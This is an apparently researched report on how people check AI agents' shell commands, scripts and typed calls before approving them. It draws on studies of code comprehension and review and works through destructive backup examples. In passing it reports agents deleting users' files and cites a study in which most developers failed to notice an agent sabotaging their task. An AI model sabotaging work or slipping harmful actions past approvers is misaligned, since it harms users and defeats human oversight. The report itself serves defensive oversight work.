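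People caught 45% to 66% of harmful requests in the three studies where judging requests was their main task. They caught 13.6% in the trial, where requests interrupted other work. Most approvals in practice also interrupt other work, so the trial is probably the better guide to everyday use, despite its limits.

The catch rates don't show that people judge shell commands better than plain descriptions, because the studies used different people, different harmful actions and different standards for harm. In the study of the simulated assistant, an action counted as harmful if it went beyond the user's request. One such action was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who judged it allowed it. Without that call, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

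## Reading a shell command before approving it

Working out what a shell command does takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make a harmful command look routine.

### An order for reading chained commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove one customer's details from a folder of exported data, and the agent proposes this:

```
cd /srv/exports; grep -l "$CUSTOMER" *.csv | xargs rm > removed.txt
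```

A careful reader can take the line in this order:

1. Split it at the separators. A semicolon runs the next command whatever happened to the previous one, `&&` runs it only if the previous one succeeded, and `||` only if it failed. A single vertical bar, the pipe, feeds one program's output to the next. This line changes folder, then searches with `grep` and passes the results to `xargs rm`. Because of the semicolon, the search and the deletion go ahead even if `/srv/exports` doesn't exist, in whatever folder the shell happens to be in.
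2. Expand the variables and wildcards. The shell replaces `$CUSTOMER` with a stored value and `*.csv` with the name of every file in the folder that ends in `.csv`. The request shows neither the value nor the names.
3. Resolve the quoting. Double quotes keep the customer's name in one piece even if it contains a space. Single quotes would prevent the replacement, and `grep` would search for the characters `$CUSTOMER`.
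4. Follow each pipe and redirection. With the option `-l`, `grep` prints the names of files that contain the text. `xargs` hands those names to `rm` as files to delete. The `>` saves whatever `rm` prints in `removed.txt`, replacing anything already in that file.
5. Ask what the last program writes, deletes or sends. Here `rm` deletes whole files, along with the details of every other customer in them.

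The user wanted to remove one customer's details, so the approver should refuse. `removed.txt` won't list the deleted files, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If `$CUSTOMER` is empty, `grep` matches every line, and the command deletes every non-empty `.csv` file.

The shell recognises quotation marks from the start, so it treats a semicolon inside them as ordinary text. A reader who begins by splitting the line has to check for this. The shell also expands variables, wildcards and other abbreviations in a fixed sequence. Li (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Bash Language Usage in Github*, notes that this sequence can be hard to follow when several expansions combine.

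### Where the backup command goes wrong

The `find` command from the backup example has no separators, variables, pipes or redirections:

```
find /backups -mtime +30 -name '*.gz' -o -name '*.dump' -delete
```

The command's wildcards are in single quotes, so the shell passes them to `find` unchanged. The only difficult part is `find`'s own expression, which follows different rules from the shell's.

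`find` evaluates the expression from left to right for each file. It joins neighbouring tests with "and", while `-o` means "or". "And" binds tighter than "or", just as multiplication binds tighter than addition in 2 × 3 + 4 × 5. `-delete` is part of the expression too. With the grouping written out, the command means:

```
(older than 30 days AND named *.gz)  OR  (named *.dump AND delete it)
```

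If the left-hand group is true for a file, `find` skips the right-hand one, because the "or" is already satisfied. Four files show what follows:

| File | Left-hand group | Right-hand group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.gz`, 45 days old | True | Skipped | Kept |
| `.gz`, 13 hours old | False, too recent | False, wrong name | Kept |
| `.dump`, 45 days old | False, wrong name | Name matches | Deleted |
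| `.dump`, 13 hours old | False, wrong name | Name matches | Deleted |

The command would delete exactly the same files without the age test, `-mtime +30`. But someone who reads the line as English will take it to mean "older than 30 days, named .gz or .dump, delete", which is what the user asked for.

The corrected command puts the two names in parentheses:

```
find /backups -mtime +30 \( -name '*.gz' -o -name '*.dump' \) -delete
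```

Now the age test and the deletion apply to both kinds of file. The backslashes stop the shell from treating the parentheses as its own syntax. `find` ignores fractions of a day, so `+30` means at least 31 days, which keeps some files slightly longer rather than deleting them too early.

An approver who notices only the danger to recent files might accept an incomplete fix that repeats `-mtime +30` before `-name '*.dump'`. That protects last night's database copy, but the command still never deletes a `.gz` file, so the disk keeps filling up.

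### A space and an empty variable

Quoting errors need no complicated expression. Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder called `old reports`:

```
FOLDER="/backups/old reports"; rm -r $FOLDER
```

The shell splits an unquoted value at its spaces, so `rm` receives two names, `/backups/old` and `reports`. If folders with those names exist, it deletes both and leaves `old reports` alone. Quoting the variable as `"$FOLDER"` in the second command prevents this. In Li's example of the same error, the split value causes a syntax error in a comparison, which is a better outcome because someone will probably notice it.

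Quotes don't help when a variable is empty:

```
rm -rf "$FOLDER"/*
```

If `FOLDER` has no value, this becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. By default, the shell gives no error when a value is missing. The approver can't see the value, so `$FOLDER` is an opaque argument, like the policy identifier in the typed call. The approver can ask the agent to write `"${FOLDER:?}"/*`, which stops with an error if the variable is empty. This protects against an empty value without anyone having to look it up, but it doesn't catch a wrong folder name.

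Agents do make mistakes like these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 27 of them, the model understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. One command with malformed quoting wiped an entire drive. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell replaces an unquoted `~` with that directory's path. An approver who knew about the stray file could easily have thought the command was correct. The reports don't show how common such errors are, because people are more likely to report a lost drive than a command that worked.

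### Experiments with confusing code

Programmers often misread short pieces of code even when reading it is their only task. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, tested 73 people on 19 small patterns in C that they suspected of causing confusion. They wrote 63 pairs of snippets, averaging four lines each. One snippet in each pair contained a suspect pattern, and the other did the same thing more plainly. Each participant wrote down what each of 84 snippets would print. Fifteen of the patterns produced significantly more wrong answers than their plain equivalents, and the researchers called these "atoms of confusion".

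*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students. For 7 of 14 patterns, students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with the plain version. Such multiples can sound worse than they are, since they can be very large when almost nobody gets the plain version wrong. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports that similar patterns in Python take readers more visual effort.

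The patterns are modestly associated with bugs in real software. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that bug-fixing changes were 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove such a pattern.

In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), 14 programmers explained their reasoning as they worked through eight C snippets each. One of the study's snippets depends on the same rule as the `find` command. It contains the condition `0 && 1 || 2`, where `&&` ("and") binds tighter than `||` ("or"). Two students got this snippet wrong, but neither error came from the binding rule. One of them didn't know that C treats 2 as true.

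A professional got the correct output for this snippet by mistakenly treating "and" and "or" as having equal priority and working from left to right. If he applied the same rule to the `find` command, he would expect it to delete every `.dump` file and the old `.gz` files. He would be wrong about the archives but would still see the danger to last night's database copy. An approver can therefore refuse a harmful command without understanding it, and someone who saw only the record of refusals would conclude that the approver had read it correctly.

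Negation can also make a command harder to understand. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* reports an experiment in which 205 professional developers generally took longer to understand logical expressions with more negations and had particular trouble with double negations. Shell commands often select files by exclusion. `find` uses `!` for "not", and `grep -v` keeps the lines that don't match. A command that deletes everything except the files matching a pattern may therefore need to be read more slowly than one that names the files to delete.

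### Patterns that select text and files

Commands such as `grep` and `sed` select text with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in which `[a-f]`, for example, matches any one letter from a to f. In *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension*, Chapman, Wang and Stolee tested 180 people recruited online who had first answered at least four of five basic questions correctly. Each participant saw 10 patterns from a set of 60 and judged which of five strings each one matched. Many of the patterns were written differently but matched the same strings.

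People did well on simple ranges. Shape of Code's *An experiment involving matching regular expressions* (2020) reports 94.0% correct answers for `tri[a-f]3` and 93.2% for the same pattern with all six letters spelled out. Only 58% of answers were correct for `[^0-9]`, which matches any character except a digit, compared with 73.3% for the equivalent `[\D]`. Guessing would get about half right. About 30 people saw each pattern, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they fit the finding that negation is hard.

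Chapman and colleagues found that a pattern's length had no statistically significant effect on how well people judged matches or composed a matching string. Their patterns contained little more than the feature under test, so this may not hold for the long expressions in some real commands.

Bai, Clee and colleagues, in *Exploring Tools and Strategies Used During Regular Expression Composition Tasks*, cite studies showing that developers can accurately tell whether a string matches a pattern. But small error rates add up when a command selects many files. If someone judged each file name correctly 94% of the time, and the errors were independent, they would get all ten of ten names right only 54% of the time.

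Developers themselves complain about the notation. In *Regexes are Hard* (2019), they described regular expressions as hard to read and hard to validate.

Shell commands can also be misread because wildcards look like regular expressions but follow different rules. In `ls | grep '.gz' | xargs rm`, a reviewer used to wildcards may read `.gz` as a file extension. But `grep` treats it as a regular expression, in which the dot stands for any character, and the pattern can match anywhere in the name. The command would also delete `blogzine.txt`, which contains "ogz".

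### From C to the command line

There is less research on the shell itself. *ShellFuzzer* (2024), a paper on automated shell testing, finds little rigorous work on shell scripts, and the exceptions it lists analyse scripts or shells rather than how people read them. The Anthropic trial and the scalex.dev game did use shell commands, but they recorded people's decisions, which can't show whether someone who approved a dangerous command misread it or didn't read it.

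The results on regular expressions apply most directly to shell commands, because `grep` and `sed` use the same notation. Reading a `find` command also requires knowing a similar rule for how "and" and "or" group. However, the effect sizes in C and Java are a poor guide to shell commands, because the researchers chose patterns they expected to confuse people, and ordinary commands may contain fewer of them.

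Other differences make shell commands harder. Each C snippet was complete, so its output didn't depend on anything outside it, whereas a command's effect depends on the files and variables on a particular computer. The C experiments also left out code that relied on complex libraries, while much of a shell command consists of options to separate programs, and an approver either knows what `-l` does in `grep` or has to guess. Participants only had to work out the output, but most approvers are in the middle of something else. On the other hand, an approver needn't predict every line of output, only recognise that the command will delete something the user wanted to keep.

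### Faults in real scripts and what a checker can find

Shell scripts written by people contain many faults that their authors missed or tolerated. Li collected about 1.3 million Bash scripts from GitHub and ran ShellCheck, a free program that checks scripts for likely mistakes without running them. Leaving aside matters of style, ShellCheck reported at least one possible problem in 80.9% of the scripts, and in 53.5% of scripts from the 1,000 most popular shell projects.

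The most commonly reported problem, found in 21.5% of the scripts, was a `cd` command that didn't handle failure, as in the customer example above. The next, found in 20.9%, was missing quotes around the output of another command. *DRIVE* (2022) reports that an older checker, ABASH, found bugs in 20 of 49 scripts.

A warning doesn't always mean a fault that matters, since a missing quote is harmless if the value never contains a space or a wildcard. Li therefore also examined 200 changes that programmers appeared to have made to fix bugs. Some contained several fixes and others turned out to be irrelevant, leaving 186. Only 2 of these corrected syntax. Another 57 corrected a misuse of Bash or its utilities, most often in these areas:

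| Area | Fixes | What ShellCheck could catch, according to Li |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 9 | Most missing quotes; fewer mix-ups between single and double quotes |
| Files and folders | 8 | Not whether a file or folder exists |
| Command options | 6 | Very few errors |
| Permissions | 6 | No errors |
| Error handling | 6 | Some errors, such as an unchecked `cd` |

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Bash in the Wild*, the journal version of the study, list the same problem areas.

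The other 127 fixes, about two-thirds, corrected the logic of the particular application. One of Li's examples changes "and" to "or" in a condition. Both versions are valid Bash, and a checker can't tell which one the programmer wanted. To find such a fault, a reviewer has to know what the script is for, and an approver has to know the same about an agent's command.

Agents' shell code can have the same quoting faults. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) describes code by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 that left variables unquoted. In another task, the model's code passed its tests, but ShellCheck warned that it could mangle backslashes in unusual input. The paper says a casual review would miss such problems. It presents a rival model and bases this claim on a couple of examples, but Li's figures make the claim plausible.

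ShellCheck would help with several of the commands in this section. It warns that the action after `-o` in the `find` command ignores the tests before it. It also warns about the unquoted `$FOLDER` and about the `rm` command that would target the whole computer if its variable were empty. In the customer example, it would report the unchecked `cd`, but not that the command deletes other customers' details. If the agent had typed the path as `/backups/old reports` without quotes, ShellCheck would not warn, because the shell reads that as two folders and deleting two folders is ordinary.

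These results suggest running a checker before the approval request appears and sending its warnings to the agent, which can then correct the command. Showing the approver every warning seems less promising. Li's rates come from whole scripts, and longer scripts drew more reports (a correlation of 0.38), so a single command should produce fewer. But if many harmless commands still carried a warning, approvers would probably learn to ignore warnings. A warning on a command that deletes or overwrites files is more likely to deserve their attention.

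### What experience changes

Experienced programmers misread less code, at least in a language they use every day. In the interviews by Gopstein and colleagues, five students made 14 errors in 40 attempts, while nine professional C++ programmers made 3 in 72, a large difference between two small groups. *How Does Experience Influence Developer Perceptions of Atoms of Confusion?*, a proposal for an experiment, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether confusing patterns affect experienced developers much. Much of the evidence for the patterns comes from students and other beginners, so it may overstate the trouble a system administrator would have with a dense command.

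Experience in one language can mislead in another. Gopstein and colleagues found that some errors came from applying another language's rules to C, and the shell offers plenty of chances to do the same. Take this command:

```
test -f today.dump || make_backup && rm yesterday.dump
```

The shell gives `&&` and `||` equal priority and works from left to right, so if `today.dump` already exists, the command skips the backup and deletes yesterday's copy, even if today's file is incomplete. A C programmer might conclude that it deletes yesterday's copy only after making a new one, because "and" binds tighter in C. The professional who was wrong about C would have read this line correctly, but he would have to switch rules for the expression inside a `find` command, where "and" does bind tighter.

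Skilled readers can also save effort by working out only what they need. One C++ library author evaluated every snippet correctly, although he struggled to calculate the remainder of 10 divided by 3. After pausing for 31 seconds, he realised that the program's result depended only on whether the remainder was zero. An approver short of time might look first for the part of a command that deletes, overwrites or sends something, and then work back to what selects its targets. In the backup command, the approver would start at `-delete` and check which tests determine what it deletes.

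Judging a command can require knowledge of the project as well as the shell. To see that `rm -rf dist/` was harmless, players of the scalex.dev game had to know that the next build would recreate the folder. Someone who works on the project would know this even with a weak grasp of `rm`, but a shell expert from another team might not. The expert also couldn't tell what `$CUSTOMER` contains just by reading a command that uses it, but would be better able to recognise that the command's safety depends on that value and ask for it before approving.

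## Reviewing a multi-line script before it runs

A script gives an approver more to read than a shell command does, but each line is often easier to follow because names and layout help explain what each part is for. In the backup example, however, the names are misleading.

### The wrong unit in the backup script

The user asked the agent to delete backups older than 30 days. These lines of the script set the age limit and delete the files:

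```python
RETENTION_DAYS = 30

def cutoff(age):
    return time.time() - age * 60 * 60

for path in old_backups(BACKUP_DIR, cutoff(RETENTION_DAYS)):
    path.unlink()
```

`time.time()` gives the current time in seconds. The helper function `cutoff` multiplies `age` by 60 × 60, the number of seconds in an hour, and subtracts the result from the current time. It therefore needs an age in hours, but the loop gives it a number of days. At three in the afternoon, the difference is as follows:

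| | What the user wanted | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit in seconds | 30 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 2,592,000 | 30 × 60 × 60 = 108,000 |
| Deletes files from before | 3 p.m., 30 days ago | 9 a.m. yesterday |
| Backups left | The last 30 nights | Last night only |

Each line is reasonable by itself. The error is that `cutoff` expects hours, but the script gives it 30, which is the right number of days. In the full script, the two lines are nine lines apart.

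Someone who checks only the deletion line sees `path.unlink()`, which deletes one file, and the user asked for files to be deleted. The line above it contains references to old backups, the backup folder and a retention period in days, which also match the request. The problem is visible only in the multiplication inside `cutoff`. An approver short of time can still start at the deletion and work back, but must get as far as the helper and do the arithmetic.

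The script's final message would hide the mistake even after the files were deleted. Suppose the folder holds 45 nights of backups, two files per night. A correct script would delete 30 files. This one would delete 88 and print "Removed 88 backups older than 30 days", because the message repeats the constant rather than the age the script used.

This fault doesn't come from confusing syntax, as the one in the `find` command did. An automatic checker probably wouldn't catch it, since hours and days are both plain numbers in Python. The agent could make such a fault easier to see by putting the unit in the name of the helper's argument. With `age_hours`, the call could read `cutoff(age_hours=RETENTION_DAYS)`, which shows the mismatch on one line. The agent could also use Python's standard `timedelta(days=30)`, which states the unit and avoids the multiplication.

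### How many reviewers would notice

The closest evidence comes from code review, in which developers read a colleague's changes before adding them to a program. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security. Each participant received one of two versions at random, each with a different security flaw.

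One flaw was SQL injection, a textbook mistake in which a program pastes a user's text straight into a database query, so an attacker can type in their own instructions. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so an employee could gain by entering a negative one. Of the 80 developers given the injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given the unchecked number. The share who found the injection was about three times as large. The paper's statement that developers were seven times more likely to find it is based on a ratio of odds.

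The wrong unit in the backup script seems closer to the unchecked number, because it is ordinary arithmetic without a well-known danger sign. It also resembles a mishandled special case, an ordinary bug that the researchers put in both versions and that 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found. As a rough guess, then, between a fifth and a half of attentive reviewers would notice the wrong unit. This is probably too high for approvers in general, because the researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, and approvers who skim are the most likely to let the script through.

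### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Even after the warning, two-thirds of all the participants whose code contained the unchecked number never found it. Some of the improvement may have come from the second look rather than the warning, since nobody looked again without a warning.

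Some participants mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability and stopped there. This accounted for eight of the reasons people gave for missing the unchecked number. An approver could do the same with a script by spotting a small mistake, having the agent correct it and then approving the new version with a serious mistake still in it.

In a second experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested instructions more directly by giving 150 people a 160-line change with two flaws and randomly assigning them to four sets of instructions. The code could write users' private details to a log file when a database query failed, and it used MD5, an outdated function that gives passwords little protection.

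| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist that fitted the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but adding a checklist, even a short one with only items relevant to the change, made no significant further difference. A checklist can remind reviewers to look at a line, but they still need to know that MD5 is weak, and participants who missed that flaw often said they lacked the knowledge to spot it.

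Without instructions to consider security, developers seem to think about it only some of the time. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports a 2022 experiment in which 124 freelance developers reviewed code. They paid attention to security intermittently, and their focus varied. One participant who had no security instructions said they had been concentrating on structure and readability.

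A short instruction to look for a particular kind of harm therefore seems more promising for an approval request than a long list. But reviewers in these experiments saw the instruction once, and they could get used to one that appears above every script and pay less attention to it.

These experiments also provide little evidence about false blocks, because every version of the code contained a flaw. In an earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite as evidence that manual security review is not very effective, thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, as signal detection theory predicts if reviewers differ mainly in how readily they report a problem. A security instruction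 might likewise work partly by making people readier to object, which would increase false blocks too.

### Understanding the change

Much of a reviewer's effort goes into working out what the code is for. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers review code, interviewed them, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but few of the comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned small, low-level logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change and its context was the key to any review.

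Reviewers sometimes catch small, low-level logic errors such as a wrong unit, and the approver may have an advantage because they asked for the work.

Reviewers also spend much of their attention on matters irrelevant to an approval. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from 32 reviews, some by professionals and some by students. About 75% of the defects didn't affect what the software visibly did. Comments on naming and layout are useful for code that a team will maintain, but the tidiness of a one-off script doesn't show whether it is safe to run, and the script in the example is both tidy and destructive.

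### Length and reading speed

The best-known advice on length comes from a vendor, Smart Bear, which analysed 2,500 reviews that 50 Cisco developers carried out over ten months using its software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and suggests that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all.

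Smart Bear sold review software, which is one reason for caution about its findings. Another is that it counted the defects reviewers found per line without knowing how many they missed. Long changes may contain more routine code and so have fewer defects per line. Writing up a defect also takes time, so some reviewers may have been slow because they found more defects, rather than the other way round.

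Independent work supports the advice on speed. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from a training method in which developers record their defects and review their own code. After allowing for several other explanations, they found that reading speed affected how many defects developers removed. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects. Developers still missed many defects, even though they already understood the programs from having written them.

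The backup script has 17 non-blank lines of code, far too few for the decline that Smart Bear found in long changes to apply. Reading it at 200 lines an hour takes about five minutes. An approver who spent six seconds on it, roughly what players of the browser game spent on each command, would be reading at about 10,000 lines an hour.

A 300-line script would take an hour and a half to review at the slower speed, and few people will stop work for that long to answer an approval request. A tool could send very long scripts back to the agent to shorten before asking for approval. Splitting a long script into several requests would be worse in one respect, because the two halves of a fault like the one in `cutoff` could end up in different requests.

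### When an AI wrote the code

People might read an agent's script more carefully than a colleague's simply because they distrust the author. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners, who reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Labels marked some passages as AI-generated, but people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

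Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) longer on a six-line passage. The difference was negligible for very short passages. But their eyes jumped the same distance between pauses. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so the researchers concluded that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

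That conclusion depends on an indirect measure. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure who found them. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have helped people find faults.

Participants looked for the mistakes they expected an AI to make. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from an AI than from a person, and said they paid little attention to the labelled code unless they had time to spare. A reader like that could easily skip the multiplication in `cutoff`. Other participants distrusted the AI's logic and focused on checking it. Several also said that strangely complicated code stood out to them if they thought an AI had written it, but the backup script is simple and looks conventional.

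The label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some of them went back and forth between the two to check that they agreed. An approver has to make the same comparison, so showing the user's request beside the script is probably worth doing. In the backup example, though, a quick comparison would be falsely reassuring, because the 30 days in the request matches `RETENTION_DAYS = 30` in the script.

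Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that teams on real projects accepted code changes co-written by an AI faster than changes written by people alone, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Reviewers may have been less careful, or the changes may have been simpler. Sabotage appears to be very hard to notice during long collaboration. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect that the agent working with them was sabotaging the task.

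### What to read first

Reading a script from top to bottom spends as much time on harmless lines as on dangerous ones. The order below starts with what the script will act on, because a line such as `path.unlink()` is hard to judge until the reader knows what `path` can be. This order is a suggestion based on how scripts cause harm, and nobody has tested it on approvers. The checklists in the 2022 experiment failed, which is a reason not to expect too much of it. Braz and colleagues also describe older experiments with mixed results. In one, a checklist helped students find more problems with half as many false alarms, while in others checklists made no difference.

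1. **Inputs and targets.** Find the folders, accounts, dates and numbers that determine what the script will touch, and follow each one to the place where the script uses it. Check the unit of every number. In the backup script, following the 30 leads straight into `cutoff`. The search with `rglob("*")` also covers every subfolder, so it would find old backups that someone had put in `/backups/keep`.
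2. **Writes and deletions.** Look for every line that changes something. In Python, `unlink` deletes a file, `rmtree` deletes a whole folder, and opening a file with the mode `"w"` empties it first. Calls to `subprocess` run other programs, which may do any of these things. The backup script has one such line, and it doesn't move files to a recycle bin.
3. **Network use.** Look for web addresses and for libraries that send or fetch data, then ask what leaves the computer and where it goes. The backup script imports only `time` and `pathlib`, neither of which sends anything to an outside service.
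4. **Loops and their bounds.** Ask what makes each loop stop and how much it could affect before then. The backup script stops when it runs out of matching files, but it has no upper limit, so it deletes 88 files as readily as 30. A line that stopped the script if it was about to delete more than 40 would have prevented the loss.
5. **Error handling.** Ask what happens next if a step fails. The backup script doesn't handle errors, so it stops at the first file it can't delete. That may leave the job half done, but it is usually safer than carrying on.

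Error handling comes last because it matters most when the script has already changed something. It can still be the most dangerous part. Suppose the agent decides to copy each old backup to online storage before deleting it:

```python
for path in old_backups(BACKUP_DIR, limit):
    try:
        upload(path)
    except Exception:
        pass
    path.unlink()
```

`except Exception: pass` makes Python ignore almost any error in the upload, so if the network is down, the script uploads nothing and still deletes every file on its list. Moving `path.unlink()` into the `try` block, directly below `upload(path)`, fixes this because a failed upload then skips the deletion. A reviewer who looked only for deletions would find `path.unlink()` but could miss that it runs even when the upload fails.

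The approver should also check that the request shows all the code. A script can import another file from the same folder or run one with `subprocess`, and the request may not display that file. Some scripts decode a block of unreadable text and run it as code. An approver can't judge what such a script does and should refuse it or ask the agent to write the code in readable form.

### Where code review is a poor guide

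Code reviewers can rely on later safeguards to catch problems they miss. One participant in the eye-tracking study said they would glance at code to see whether it did something "absolutely stupid" and would otherwise depend on the tests. In the 2022 experiment, a reviewer who missed the MD5 flaw assumed that someone else would assess security separately. These habits are sensible in a team with tests and several reviewers, but a one-off script normally has neither, so it is first tested when it runs on the real files.

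Teams can also revert a change to a program when it turns out to be wrong, because version control keeps the previous version. Reverting the backup script would not restore the backups it deleted, so the company would still have only last night's.

Reviewing was also the participants' main task, whereas even developers who say they review code carefully often approve actions without close review. The rates from code review are therefore probably closer to the best an approval step can achieve than to its results in daily use.

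In some ways, though, the approver's job is easier than a code reviewer's. A code reviewer often has to understand how a change fits into a large program, while a short script can be complete in itself. The approver also doesn't have to find every defect in the script. Refusing it causes little delay, because the agent can rewrite 17 lines in seconds, and the approver doesn't have to worry about offending a colleague.

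A script also shows the whole plan in one place. If the agent in the invoice example had used a single script, the approver could have seen one line writing the raw rows to `report.csv` and another, a few lines later, sending that file to the auditor.

Separate calls can each name their exact target, so if the agent asked to delete the backups one at a time, an approver might well notice a file with yesterday's date. But the approver couldn't tell from any single request that the agent was about to delete all the others too.

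## Checking a typed call and its arguments

A typed call leaves the approver much less to read than a script does, and no syntax to untangle. The backup example comes down to one function name and two values:

```
delete_backups(location="/backups", retention_policy="rp-7f3a")
```

This call cannot contain either of the earlier mistakes, because it has no "and" or "or" for the agent to group wrongly, as it did in the `find` command, and no arithmetic in which to confuse hours with days, as it did in the script. The function's own code might contain either mistake, but a developer wrote it once and could test it on spare files.

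Software can also enforce limits on a typed call, because each value has a defined purpose. The developer of `delete_backups` could make it accept only a few listed folders, so that the software rejects `location="/"` before anyone has to judge it. A similar rule for shell commands is harder to write, since `rm`, `find -delete` and a line of Python can all delete the same folder. An agent also can't easily slip a second operation into a typed value. If it put `/backups; rm -rf /` in the `location` field, the function would look for a folder with that name, unless the developer had written the function to insert the value into a shell command.

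But such limits stop only the values that break a rule, and `rp-7f3a` breaks none.

### A valid identifier for the wrong thing

An approver can confirm that `delete_backups` is the right function and `/backups` is the right folder. But they have to look up policy rp-7f3a in the backup software, or refuse the call and ask the agent, to find out that it keeps backups for only 30 hours. They probably won't do either if they have already approved twenty such calls without trouble.

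Atlassian, which makes project-management software, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes in April 2022 because of a similar mistake. One team asked another to remove an old app from those sites, but supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion function accepted both kinds and deleted whatever they referred to, without a warning. Colleagues had reviewed the script that called this function. According to Atlassian, they concentrated on which function the script called and how, and didn't check what the identifiers referred to.

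The reviewers checked everything they could judge by reading, but the fault was in a part they couldn't judge that way. If the function had used a stricter type that accepted only app identifiers, the software would have rejected every site identifier, even if reviewers had approved the script. Atlassian (2022) later prioritized "soft" deletes, which keep data recoverable for a time, along with staged deletion and a tested way to restore lost data. These measures limit the damage even when reviewers miss a mistake.

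Stricter types wouldn't catch the fault in the backup call, though, because rp-7f3a is the right kind of identifier but refers to the wrong policy.

### Five kinds of opaque argument

Identifiers are only one kind of opaque argument. The invented calls below all look routine:

| Kind of argument | Harmless-looking call | What the approver can't easily see | What the request could show |
|---|---|---|---|
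| Identifier | `delete_backups(retention_policy="rp-7f3a")` | The policy keeps only 30 hours of backups | The policy's rule |
| Embedded query or code | `email_customers(filter="country = 'DE' OR country = 'AT' AND consented = true")` | The email goes to all German customers, including those who never consented | A separate field for each condition |
| Address or recipient | `share_file(file="prices.pdf", with="partners@example.com")` | The address is a mailing list that includes a competitor | The people on the list |
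| File contents | `send_file(file="report.csv", to="auditor@example.com")` | The file contains raw invoice rows | Where the contents came from |
| Breadth of scope | `grant_access(user="lee", role="editor", scope="workspace")` | The workspace includes the salary folder | How many folders and files the permission covers |

The embedded query is a borderline case, because an expert can work out part of its effect. In database queries, as in `find`, "and" binds tighter than "or", so the test for consent applies only to Austria. This is the same mistake that ruined the `find` command, but inside an argument. A typed call is easy to check only if its arguments are easy to check. A function such as `run_command(command="...")` is a more extreme case, because it is formally a typed call but its one argument is a shell command, which is as hard to read as any other.

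An approval request that only names a file, such as `python3 setup.py`, looks routine whatever the file contains. Zhong and colleagues identify uninformative approval requests as a contributing factor in 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. Some of those requests were short, like this one, and others were long commands that were hard to interpret.

Too broad a scope can be the hardest problem to notice, because every word in the call is easy to read. An approver who wanted Lee to edit one document may read "editor" and "lee", find both correct, and never check what else is in the workspace.

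### Rewriting the backup call

The backup call needs an argument that states the rule, and a count of the files that match it. Suppose again that the folder holds 45 nights of backups, with two files per night:

```
delete_backups(location="/backups", older_than_days=30)

Will delete 30 of 90 files
```

The approver can now compare the 30 days in the call with the 30 days in the user's instruction. The argument's name includes the unit, so the approver knows that 30 means days. If the agent asked for `older_than_days=1`, the approver would see the wrong number and a count of 88 files out of 90. The developer could also make the function reject any value below seven.

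The count also helps the approver catch mistakes in code they never see. If the developer of `delete_backups` had confused hours with days, the call would still show `older_than_days=30`, but the count would be 88. This works only if the code that selects files for deletion also produces the count. If the agent calculated the count separately, it might report 30 files while the function deleted 88. The count is a simple effects preview, and like any preview, it can be out of date by the time the approver answers.

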